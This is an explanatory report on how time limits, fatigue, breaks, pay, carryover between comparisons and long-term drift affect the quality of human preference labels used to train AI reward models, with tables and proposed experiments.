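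AI systems can help raters check facts, the step they are most likely to skip. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers, and their accuracy improved. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same problem with AI-written critiques, since a rater might always defer to a persuasive explanation.

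An AI verdict is one more surface cue for a rater with little time, because it takes a second to read but minutes to check. Search results also save time, but the rater still has to compare them with the claim. A developer who adds an assistant and then shortens the time limit could lose the benefit of that comparison, because raters would have time to read the verdict but not the evidence.

De Langis and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy of asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer. This would make it harder to stop reading halfway, but would also lengthen the task. Raters paid a fixed amount per task would have to make up the time elsewhere, most likely by checking fewer facts.

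### Separating haste from taste

Some of the preference for longer answers is a real preference for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favor detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem. Raters who judged by length alone would not have marked down the longest answers, so these raters must have noticed at least some of the content.

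Raters with plenty of time also use shortcuts. The lawyers could have spent ten times as long as they did. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one reward model learned from people who had judged arguments without a time limit. False approvals still rose by 24 percentage points after training with it, about as much as with the other reward model. The training was flawed, so this is weak evidence, but a longer time limit clearly doesn't guarantee careful reading.

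No published experiment appears to randomly vary the time people have to compare AI answers. Hosking, de Langis, Yang and their colleagues let people set their own pace, and Wen and colleagues gave all judges of a task the same time limit. Shi and colleagues changed the screen, which affected the time only indirectly. The closest evidence is the 2022 reading test in which 30 more seconds barely improved accuracy, but people in that test answered questions about a passage instead of comparing AI answers.

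A suitable experiment would vary the time limit and the surface cue separately. Suppose raters on hourly pay compare a 500-word answer with a version padded to 700 words that adds no information. A random half get three minutes and the rest get twelve. If raters choose the padded version 68% of the time under the short limit and 56% under the long one, the short limit accounts for 12 percentage points. The other 6 points above an even split come from taste, or from habits that extra time doesn't change. The same design would work for headings, a confident tone or a false claim near the end.

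The experimenters would also have to record what people read, because raters given twelve minutes may still decide after two. If the results were the same under both time limits, the record would show whether reading more made no difference or nobody had read more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference, they would need about 250 comparisons in each group, ideally each by a different rater. At $15 an hour, wages would total less than $1,000 even if everyone used all the time allowed.

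## Fatigue within a working session

A rater who reads two answers carefully at nine in the morning may skim a similar pair at four in the afternoon, even though the pay and time limit are the same. Tiredness is the usual explanation, but it can mean several things, each of which would affect the labels differently. The rater's attention may slip during monotonous work, boredom may make them stop trying, or upsetting material may distress them.

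### Attention, boredom and distress

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long task the vigilance decrement. In the first laboratory studies of it in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch or listen for rare, brief signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was clear after the first half hour. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Later studies found that people also respond more slowly as they miss more signals.

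Vigilance usually declines early in a task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* places the decline in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. The decline also depends on how demanding the task is. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to respond to most signals and hold back on a few. When the task was demanding, they held back correctly 59% of the time in the first of four blocks and 50% in the last. When it was less demanding, they stayed at about 65% throughout.

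Comparing two answers differs from the vigilance tasks used in laboratories. At 12 minutes per comparison, a rater finishes only two or three in the time it takes attention to decline in those tasks, so attention could slip partway through a single answer. The most similar part of the rater's work is checking for false claims, which, like the signals in vigilance tasks, are rare and easy to miss.

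Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which participants responded to words for four-legged animals. Participants seemed to get worse at telling these from other words. But when the researchers looked only at the hard cases, where the other word named an animal without four legs, participants had only become more reluctant to respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that motivation and effort drive this reluctance, in which case attention and willingness are hard to separate. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still described the cause as unresolved after more than 75 years.

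These possibilities affect labels differently. A rater who stops looking for a while gives effectively random answers, which adds random error. A rater who grows reluctant to call a claim false will more often choose a confident but mistaken answer, which biases the labels toward such answers. One explanation for the reluctance is that people at first overestimate how common the signals are and then lower their estimate. A rater who finds no errors in ten answers may likewise come to expect fewer.

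Boredom can lower quality even in people who aren't tired. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes an experiment in which 2,471 online workers were hired to label images. Those who knew that their labels would be thrown away scored 0.88 on a coarse measure of quality, compared with 0.90 for those who knew nothing about the purpose and 0.93 for those who had a meaningful purpose. The workers whose labels would be thrown away labeled about as many images as those who knew nothing about the purpose, but took less care.

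In principle, decision times can show whether a rater has become less attentive or less willing to make an effort. In the drift-diffusion model, a less attentive rater gathers evidence more slowly (lower v), while a bored rater decides on less evidence (lower a). The table starts from the fairly difficult comparison used earlier, with v = 0.5 and a = 2.

| State of the rater | v | a | Mean decision time | Correct choices |
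|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 88% |
| Less attentive | 0.35 | 2 | 3.45 | 80% |
| Less willing to try | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.69 | 80% |
| More practiced | 0.65 | 2 | 2.65 | 93% |
| More practiced but less willing | 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.55 | 86% |

The inattentive rater and the unwilling one make equally many mistakes, but one slows down and the other speeds up.

Bored raters may also repeat themselves. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that three people's average runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9 over successive batches. A vendor collecting preference labels can check for repetition by counting consecutive clicks on the same side of the screen. If the software places the answers left and right at random, a careful rater's runs should average two clicks, while a rater who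 repeats the last click 70% of the time will average 3.3. Random placement also keeps the errors from this repetition from systematically favoring one model, as they would if that model's answers always appeared on the same side.

Distress could change which answers a rater prefers without making the rater slower or less consistent. A rater who has read threats for two hours might start to prefer the more cautious answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their hypothesis about such shifts mainly on evidence of psychological strain in content moderation and similar work.

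### Practice and the order of items

Practice has the opposite effect to fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people labeled tweets faster as they progressed through the early part of a session, with most of the speedup in the first 25 tweets or so. The analysis excluded tweets after the fiftieth, partly because the data contained possible signs of fatigue. If practice depends on the number of items, a rater who spends 12 minutes on each comparison would need about five hours to complete the first 25.

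Practice can hide a loss of care. In the last row of the table above, the rater takes half as long as at the start but is only two percentage points less accurate. A vendor that tracked accuracy alone would see almost no change.

Differences in item difficulty can also give a misleading picture of fatigue. Suppose half of the raters compare an easy set of items first and a hard set second, the other half do the reverse, and fatigue lowers every rater's accuracy by six percentage points in the second half of the session.

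| | Correct in first half | Correct in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set first | 90% | 72% |
| Hard set first | 78% | 84% |
| Average of both groups | 84% | 78% |

Accuracy would appear to drop sharply if we looked only at the first group, and to improve with practice if we looked only at the second. Averaging the two groups gives the correct estimate because each set appears equally often early and late. With many items, randomizing the order for each rater achieves the same balance.

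Randomizing the order of items lets a researcher measure the combined effect of practice and fatigue. To separate the two, the researcher could also give a randomly chosen half of the raters a ten-minute break midway through the session. People keep most of what they have learned over a break that short, while some of their fatigue should fade. If the raters who had a break then do better than the others, the difference is a rough measure of how much fatigue was reducing label quality.

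In 2011, Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next. Critics pointed out that the cases did not come in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break, so the order of cases could explain some of the drop.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts generally matched the final reports less closely as the workday went on, with some recovery around lunch. This decline may not be due to fatigue alone, because scans don't arrive at a hospital in random order and afternoon scans may be harder.

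### How much labels change during a session

Mou and colleagues also looked for changes in accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat or truck, and answered ten attention checks. Workers averaged 94.9% accuracy. Between the first 100 images and the second, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

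Such a large drop would almost never happen by chance to a worker of average accuracy, but it would happen about 7% of the time to one who labels only half of the images correctly. The count doesn't show that workers in general got worse, because others may have improved by as much. Still, large declines were clearly rare in this task. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), which covers millions of image labels, mostly over longer periods, also didn't find the large decline its researchers had expected from fatigue.

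For their main experiments, Mou and colleagues picked three workers with clear changes in accuracy. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% correct around images 100 to 120, close to guessing, and then recovered. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, and slipped in the second half before partly recovering. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images can't explain the drops. Because the researchers chose these three for their changes in accuracy, the cases don't show how common such changes are.

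The worker who briefly dropped to 15% still passed nine of the ten attention checks. With about one check for every 20 images, a lapse of 20 images will typically include only one. Golden questions have the same weakness when a vendor uses them sparingly, and will often miss a rater who stops reading for an hour, though they can identify one who guesses all day.

Surveys provide better evidence on long sessions, because researchers have randomized the order of the questions. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) did this in interviews about household finances that lasted two to three hours. An extra hour of interviewing before a question made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip it. Skipped questions biased the totals downward, because unreported expenses weren't counted, and an extra hour reduced recorded spending on food by 25%. The effect was similar in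 phone surveys where people already knew the questions, so familiarity with a task doesn't necessarily protect against fatigue.

Raters who skip the end of a long answer may produce a similar bias. But Jeong and colleagues measured skipped questions in spoken interviews, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a tired rater would skip a paragraph.

Fatigue can also shift scores. In *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho had people rate the tasks that make up a job, for example by importance, with blocks of tasks in random order. Tasks shown later got lower average ratings. A general shift would matter less in preference labeling, because a rater who takes half a point off both answers still prefers the same one. But fatigue could change preferences if it made the rater harsher on long answers than on short ones.

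Evidence from comparisons of texts is weaker. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people chose which of two documents seemed human, one from a control group and one from a treatment group. They chose the control document in 45.87% of the early pairs, 45.74% of the middle ones and 46.03% of the late ones. These stable rates are only weak evidence against fatigue, because the choices were so close to an even split that even a large loss of attention would barely change the rate. If a further 30% of the late choices had been coin flips, the rate would have risen by only 1.2 percentage points.

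In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven raters compared AI stories, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per comparison, or about five hours for all 60. The researchers plotted the times to look for fatigue and found that the one rater whose speed had worried them kept a steady pace. This doesn't rule out fatigue, since attention and willingness can fall together and have opposite effects on speed.

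Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that the quality of comparisons of AI answers fell by 0.08 an hour among people who made a simple choice between two answers, and by 0.03 among people who used sliders to express support, opposition and doubt. These figures are too uncertain to use in planning a working day, because each group had only five people and Du doesn't define the measure of quality. If 0.08 meant eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who started at 88% would be guessing within five hours.

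### Breaks and diversions

In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested short breaks on three Mechanical Turk tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, and identifying the subject of an image. They recruited 30 workers for each combination of task and break condition, 270 in all. Some workers got a comic to read from time to time, others got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings, and the rest got no breaks. Workers had at least an hour of work available and could leave whenever they liked.

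The researchers measured how long people kept working and fitted a regression for each task. The coefficients appear to refer to the number of items completed. If so, they imply the following averages.

| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 |

Comic breaks and game breaks both kept people rating articles for longer than working without breaks, and comic breaks also kept them merging entries for longer. Game breaks made people quit the quick image task sooner. The differences for comic breaks on the image task and game breaks on merging entries could be due to chance.

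Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Breaks also changed who was still working. If bored people stay because of a comic, they will produce more of the labels, which could hide an improvement in each person's work. Testing the effect on quality would require everyone to complete the same number of items.

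The same research group later tested occasional games and cartoons, which they called micro-diversions (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015, *And Now for Something Completely Different*). According to *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, the diversions kept workers for longer and made them respond faster without lowering quality. They seemed to help more on complex tasks. Comparing long answers is more like rating articles than identifying images, so diversions might well keep raters working longer, but neither experiment gives much reason to expect better labels.

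Research on other kinds of work suggests the same. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 employees and students in total. People who had a break felt 0.35 standard deviations less tired, so the average person with a break felt less tired than about 64% of those without one. Performance improved by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

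Albulescu and colleagues found that breaks significantly improved performance only on less demanding mental tasks, and that longer breaks helped more. They suggest that recovery from very draining work may take more than ten minutes. Feeling better after a five-minute break is therefore a poor guide to whether a rater is judging better.

Performance on monotonous watching tasks may recover more quickly with breaks. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses. Feedback also helped in Mackworth's studies. A vendor could provide it cheaply by telling raters immediately when they miss a golden question, but this would reveal which questions are golden, so the vendor could not reuse them with the same people.

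### Switching tasks and ending sessions

Raters can relieve boredom by switching to another kind of task, and they still produce labels. The effect on preference labels is untested, and switching requires some readjustment. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspected that their game failed to help with database entries because it was too different from the task and people had to readjust afterwards. A rater who moves from medical answers to computer code has to recall another set of guidelines, and may skip this if the time is unpaid. Switching topics under the same guidelines would probably require less readjustment.

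A vendor could also send work elsewhere when a rater tires. Mou and colleagues built a system that chooses, for each image, between an AI classifier's answer and a person's. When they replayed the answers of the worker who got much worse after 120 images, accounting for time in the session raised the system's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. However, the system had learned the worker's pattern from those same answers. It would have much less data on a new rater, and it needs correct answers to train on, which most preference comparisons don't have.

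Limiting session length is sensible, but recent studies have done it as a precaution, without testing whether it helps. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), people scored 620 AI answers each against reference answers, with instructions to do at most 60 per session and to rest between sessions. Each person worked for about 60 hours, or nearly six minutes per answer. At that pace, 60 answers take almost six hours, but people reported working only one to four hours a day, so the limit was too high to shorten a typical day's work. The researchers also balanced the order of items so that tiredness would affect every model equally. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't make people score each answer more carefully.

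*Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) gave every participant a mandatory break of fixed length halfway through. Even so, only 264 of the 407 submissions passed the attention checks. The rejected submissions had a median response time of 4.5 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for the others. The break clearly didn't stop some people from rushing, but since everyone got it, the study can't show how many would have failed without it.

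To test a session limit properly, a vendor could randomly assign raters to sessions of two, four or six hours, give everyone the same mix of comparisons in random order, and repeat some pairs to measure self-consistency. The shortest limit might not be the best, because raters need some time to settle in, and with one-hour sessions this would take up a larger share of their work. A limit at one vendor also doesn't stop raters from continuing to work on another platform.

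### Who pays for a break

If a rater needs 12 minutes per comparison, taking a ten-minute break every hour reduces their output from five comparisons an hour to about 4.2, assuming they work at the same speed after the break.

| Payment | Rater earns per hour | Wage cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| $15 per hour, breaks paid | $15 | $3.60 |
| $15 per hour, breaks unpaid | $12.50 | $3 |
| $3 per comparison | $12.50 | $3 |
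| $30 per finished batch of ten | $12.50 | $3 |

If the vendor doesn't pay for the break, the rater loses $2.50 an hour, while the vendor and the developer benefit from any improvement in the labels. A rater on a piece rate can recover the money only by working faster, finishing each comparison in ten minutes instead of 12. Optional breaks are therefore least attractive to the raters who already have the most reason to rush. Rzeszotarski and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the breaks inside the tasks and adjusting the pay so that nobody lost money.

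Even a paid break can count against a rater who has a productivity target. If the vendor divides all clocked time by the number of comparisons, the break raises the rater's average from 12 minutes to 14.4, and the rater misses a target of 13 minutes. The vendor could avoid this by leaving breaks out of the average.

Paid breaks raise the vendor's cost per label by 20%, but better labels could justify the expense. In the careful-share model, the difference between the recorded preference rate and one half is proportional to η, so the number of labels needed to measure a preference with the same precision is roughly proportional to 1/η². Raising η from 0.70 to 0.77 reduces that number by 17%, which is just enough to cover the cost of the break. Breaks could be worth more than this if tired raters make directional errors, because extra labels can't correct them.

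## How the previous comparison affects the next one

A rater who is fresh and in no hurry can still judge a pair differently depending on what came before it. This effect, called carryover, can push a judgment in either direction.

### Anchoring, contrast and alternation

Suppose a rater scores AI answers from 0 to 100 and has just given an excellent answer 95. The next answer deserves 70. If the rater starts from 95 and doesn't adjust far enough, the rater might give it 75. This pull toward the previous score is called anchoring, or assimilation. If the excellent answer instead raises the rater's standards, the next one might get 65, which is a contrast effect.

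Raters may also expect labels to alternate. People tend to think that chance produces fewer streaks than it does, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A rater who has preferred the left-hand answer three times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due, and favor it before reading either answer.

Raters sometimes notice carryover themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater who scored texts for subjectivity reported a contrast effect, tending to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

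### Estimating carryover

Researchers usually estimate carryover with a regression such as

current score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × quality + random error

where quality might be an expert's score for the current item. Suppose b₀ is 15, b₁ is 0.1 and b₂ is 0.7, and the current answer has a quality of 60. Its expected score is 66 if the previous answer got 90, but 60 if the previous answer got 30. A positive b₁ indicates assimilation, while a negative one indicates contrast or alternation. For yes-or-no labels, b₁ can express a change in probability, so −0.08 means that a yes is eight percentage points less likely after another yes.

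Two things can distort b₁ even when there is no carryover. Generous raters give high scores to everything, so their high scores follow other high scores, and b₁ is positive unless the researcher adjusts for each rater's usual score. Batches with a fixed mix of items push b₁ in the negative direction. If every batch contains four good items and two bad ones in random order, the next item is good 60% of the time after a good item and 80% of the time after a bad one. A rater who labeled every item correctly would then have a b₁ of −0.2 in a regression that left out item quality.

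### Scores on a scale

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, applied this regression to existing labels from online workers. In one task, workers scored how well a machine translation captured a sentence's meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Among workers who passed the quality checks most clearly, b₁ was only 0.03. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still deciding how to use the scale at the start.

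Workers who failed the checks had a b₁ of 0.19, which didn't fall as they scored more translations. Their scores responded weakly to the quality of the translation, with a b₂ of 0.26 compared with 0.74 for the best workers. A one-point change in the previous score therefore affected their next score about three quarters as much as a one-point change in the translation's quality.

Studies of search engines have found that one judgment can pull the next toward it or push it away. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) had 220 people label web pages as bad, good or perfect matches for a search query. One group judged only the target pages, while two other groups first judged a different page for the same query. After a good or perfect page, people tended to repeat that label. After a bad page, they became less likely to call the next one bad.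 A single carryover coefficient, b₁, would average these opposite effects and could be near zero even when both were present.

Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, found a contrast effect after a longer run of documents. They varied the quality of the first 20 documents people judged and compared the labels on the next 28. Labels were about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale after a high-quality start than after a low-quality one. Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that 20 documents change what people expect of the whole collection, while a single document changes only what they expect of the next one. This would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

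Carryover also appears in routine work by trained judges on hourly pay. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined more than 300,000 labels that almost 600 judges gave to Bing search results. Judges who began a session with the label "perfect" used it 47% more often than usual later in the session. Judges were most likely to repeat their first label on the second item, and this tendency faded to chance level some time after the tenth. Leniency could explain the 47% increase, since lenient judges would give high labels throughout a session, but it would not explain the fading.

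### Yes-or-no decisions

When people choose between two options, the evidence mostly suggests alternation or contrast. Mathur and colleagues found a negative b₁, meaning that workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer, in two such tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another and deciding which of two events happened first. If a reasonably accurate worker had a 50% chance of answering "true" after a "false", the chance after a "true" would be about 46% in the sentence task. The same calculation for the event task gives a 36% chance of repeating an answer.

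Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found an effect in the same direction among professionals. US asylum judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect was 3.3 points among similar cases on the same day, excluding judges who almost always decided one way. Among pitches that cameras showed in the same place, baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike.

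A negative b₁ could mean that people expected decisions to alternate (the gambler's fallacy) or that they compared each case with the last (a contrast effect). If contrast were the cause, an outstanding case should reduce the chance of a favorable next decision more than a merely acceptable one would. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern among judges or loan officers, which favors the gambler's fallacy, but they couldn't rule out contrast because their measures of case quality were imperfect.

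Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, instead measured how an item's place in the batch affects its label. They had 908 people label tweets in batches of 50. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Either contrast with earlier offensive tweets or fatigue could explain this. The researchers couldn't tell which because everyone who labeled a batch saw the tweets in the same order.

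### Haste and pay

The drift-diffusion model predicts that carryover is worse when raters hurry. Suppose a comparison is fairly difficult, with a drift (v) of 0.5, and the rater's expectation gives one answer a head start of 0.25. With a threshold (a) of 2, the rater picks the better answer 91% of the time when the head start favors it and 84% when it favors the other answer. With a threshold of 1, the figures are 83% and 61%. Halving the threshold widens the gap from 7 to 22 percentage points because the rater gathers less evidence to outweigh the expectation.

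The umpires fit this prediction in one respect: they relied more on the previous call when the current pitch was hard to judge. In slides on the same research, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) report an effect of 3.5 percentage points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones. A rater who skims will be uncertain about some comparisons that would be obvious on a careful read.

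An experiment with loan officers in India tested incentives more directly by randomly assigning the payment scheme. The officers reviewed real past applications, six per session. The table shows how much approving one loan changed the chance of approving the next, in percentage points. "Moderate" officers approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions.

| Payment | All officers | Moderate officers |
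|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees for any approval, nothing for a rejection | −8 | −23 |
| 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for any rejection | −1 | −5 |
| 50 rupees for approving a good loan, minus 100 for approving a bad one | +1 | −5 |

Most sessions contained exactly four good loans, and a fixed mix like this can create a negative b₁. But adjusting for each loan's true quality only shrank b₁ from −8 to −7. Officers who had worked out the mix should also have used it most when accuracy paid best.

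Carryover was clearly lower when officers were paid for accuracy, but the first scheme is a poor proxy for an hourly wage because it rewarded approvals and made every rejection cost the officer money. Some officers may have rejected a loan now and then mainly to look conscientious, which could add to the alternation. Officers paid the same for either decision might have shown a smaller effect.

The effect was also smaller when officers spent longer on the current file, by about six points for each doubling of time, according to the slides by Chen and colleagues. The officers set their own pace, so those who read longer may have been more careful in other ways too. The evidence would have been stronger if the experimenters had varied the time allowed.

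Anchoring may respond to pay for a different reason. If people keep adjusting away from a starting guess only while further thought seems worth the time, they should adjust less when taking longer costs them money. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017) tested this prediction. Under a piece rate, each extra minute spent on a comparison lowers the rater's hourly earnings.

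### Whether comparing two answers helps

Carryover that makes a rater stricter overall shouldn't change which answer they prefer, because it affects both answers equally. The same is true of fatigue that lowers every score. Raters comparing pairs also don't have to remember what a score of 70 means. Results from scoring tasks therefore probably overstate the risk that carryover poses to preference labels.

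A rater's habit of repeating or switching sides can still carry over from one comparison to the next. Suppose that on one comparison in ten, a rater chooses a side only because of the last click. If the software places the answers at random, those choices are effectively coin flips, and an answer the rater would otherwise choose 80% of the time is chosen 77% of the time. A vendor can check the record of clicks for alternation as well as repetition. A rater who switches sides 60% of the time has runs on the same side that average about 1.7 clicks, shorter than the two that random placement should produce.

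Some people also favor one side regardless of what came before. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two pages of search results that differed only in background color, one white and one a neon green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, and 21% did when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, being on the left raised a page's share of preferences by only about 2%.

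When raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, the previous comparison can affect their rating. After a pair in which one answer was dangerously wrong, a modest difference may seem trivial, and the rater may click "slightly better" instead of "better". This does no harm if the developer keeps only the choice of answer, but it distorts training that uses the strength of the preference.

Carryover can also change which answer wins if it affects only one of the two. A rater who has just caught a false tax claim in a confident answer about student loans may distrust the next confident answer, even if it is correct. Familiarity could instead lead raters to favor a model whose answers keep appearing. Bing judges scored a page about 0.5 points higher out of 100 for each previous time they had seen its website, although sites that come up often may also be better. These studies used other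 tasks, so the size of such effects in preference labels is uncertain.

### Why raters should not share an order

Vendors often have several raters label the same batch and then combine their labels. Mathur and colleagues describe a common practice of shuffling the items once and showing every rater the same order. Each item then follows the same previous item for every rater, so they tend to make the same carryover errors.

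In the translation data, sentences that followed a high-scoring translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12.

Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose raters choose the better answer 75% of the time on average, but the preceding pair lowers this to 65% on half the comparisons and raises it to 85% on the rest. The table shows the outcome for five raters.

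| | Shared order | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority, all comparisons | 13% | 10% |
| Wrong majority, unfavorable half | 24% | none share an unfavorable order |
| Agreement between two raters | 65% | 63% |

Raters agree slightly more when they share an order, even though the majority is wrong more often. A vendor that judged its process by agreement between raters would therefore choose the shared order, despite its less accurate majority labels.

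The remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each rater, which takes almost no effort. Each label still contains some carryover, but the errors differ between raters and largely cancel in an average. When only one rater labels each comparison, random order still keeps carryover from consistently favoring one model, as could happen if a developer always showed one model's answers after those of a much better model.

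Mixing topics can reduce the carryover itself. Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing search queries within a session so that successive items are clearly different. The asylum decisions support this, since the effect was about six percentage points when successive applicants had the same nationality and two when they didn't. But mixing also means raters have to readjust more often.

Starting a session with calibration items, which raters judge to settle their standards, could keep some early anchoring out of the labels that follow. The items should range from near ties to clear wins, because Scholer and colleagues' results suggest that a one-sided set would shift later labels. Ten full-length comparisons would take about two hours, so a few short pairs are more realistic.

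A developer can also estimate carryover during training and remove it. For a habit about sides, the reward model's formula becomes

P(left answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_left − r_right + cs)))

where s is 1 if the rater chose the left answer last time and −1 if they chose the right. If c is −0.2 and the answers are equally good, the rater chooses the left one 45% of the time after choosing left and 55% after choosing right. The developer keeps the scores and drops c after training. This requires a record of who labeled what, in which order and on which side, and it corrects only the habit that the formula describes. Contrast would need another term, such as the quality of the previous pair.

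Replacing raters with a language model may not avoid the problem. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) examined whether earlier documents influence a model's relevance judgments when it assesses several in one batch. Unlike a person, however, a model can judge each item in a fresh conversation, so earlier items can't influence it.

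## Changes in a rater's standards over days and months

Drift is a lasting change, over days or months, in how a rater judges the same kind of item, whereas carryover comes from comparisons the rater has just made. Suppose a rater in March prefers the student loan answer with clear headings and a false tax claim. By June, the rater has seen dozens of false claims about tax and prefers the plain answer. The labels conflict, but the later one is better, so drift doesn't always lower label quality.

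### Where drift comes from

Raters learn the guidelines and begin to notice errors they used to miss. They may also forget rules that rarely apply. When a developer revises the guidelines, raters who aren't paid to read the revision may adopt the new standards late or not at all.

Reviewers can also change a rater's standards. If they keep overruling a rater who prefers short answers, the rater will probably start choosing longer ones. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of persuasion techniques in which raters' behavior changed significantly under supervision. Raters who lose interest over several months may also get into the habit of deciding on little evidence.

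Labels from a long project can change from month to month even if every rater's standards stay the same, because the AI answers, the prompts and the group of raters may change. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, raters called far more pairs nearly equal or said they were unsure, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Over the same weeks, new raters joined, existing ones became more practiced and the conversations grew longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the next version, the developers also made prompts more complex after each round.

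### Why falling agreement doesn't identify the cause

A fall in agreement between two raters can have several causes. Suppose they compare pairs on which 90% of careful people prefer the same answer. If both are always careful, they agree 82% of the time. Any of three changes could lower that to 68% some months later. Each rater may now flip a coin on a random quarter of the pairs and judge the rest carefully. The answers may have become closer in quality, so that only 80% of careful people prefer the same one. Or one rater may not have changed, while the other now sides with the majority on 72.5% of pairs instead of 90%.

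The same uncertainty affects *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, in which three students paid by the hour labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop between the fourth and fifth. As described earlier, runs of identical labels also lengthened, to as much as 1.7–1.9 on average, most clearly for two of the three students.

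This looks like declining care, but a different mix of tweets could also lengthen the runs. If tweets come in random order, the average run length is about 1/(1 − s), where s is the chance that two tweets have the same label. With three equally common labels, the average is 1.5. If a later batch is 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average rises to 1.85, even if the rater labels every tweet carefully.

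The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, so speed doesn't explain the later fall in agreement. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. But long gaps were much more common in later batches, so something else that had changed by then may have lowered agreement. Students who labeled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking.

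A vendor could separate many of these causes with two kinds of test item. Hidden repeats are pairs that a rater has judged before and sees again without warning. Fixed reference pairs are saved pairs of answers that every rater judges in every period. The table shows how each cause would typically affect the results on these items.

| Cause | Agreement on new pairs | Agreement on reference pairs | A rater's changes on hidden repeats |
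|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers become closer in quality | Falls | Unchanged | No more than usual |
| Raters guess more often | Falls | Falls | More, in both directions |
| One rater's standard shifts | Falls | Falls | More for that rater, mostly in one direction |
| Everyone's standard shifts together | About the same | About the same | More for everyone, mostly in one direction |
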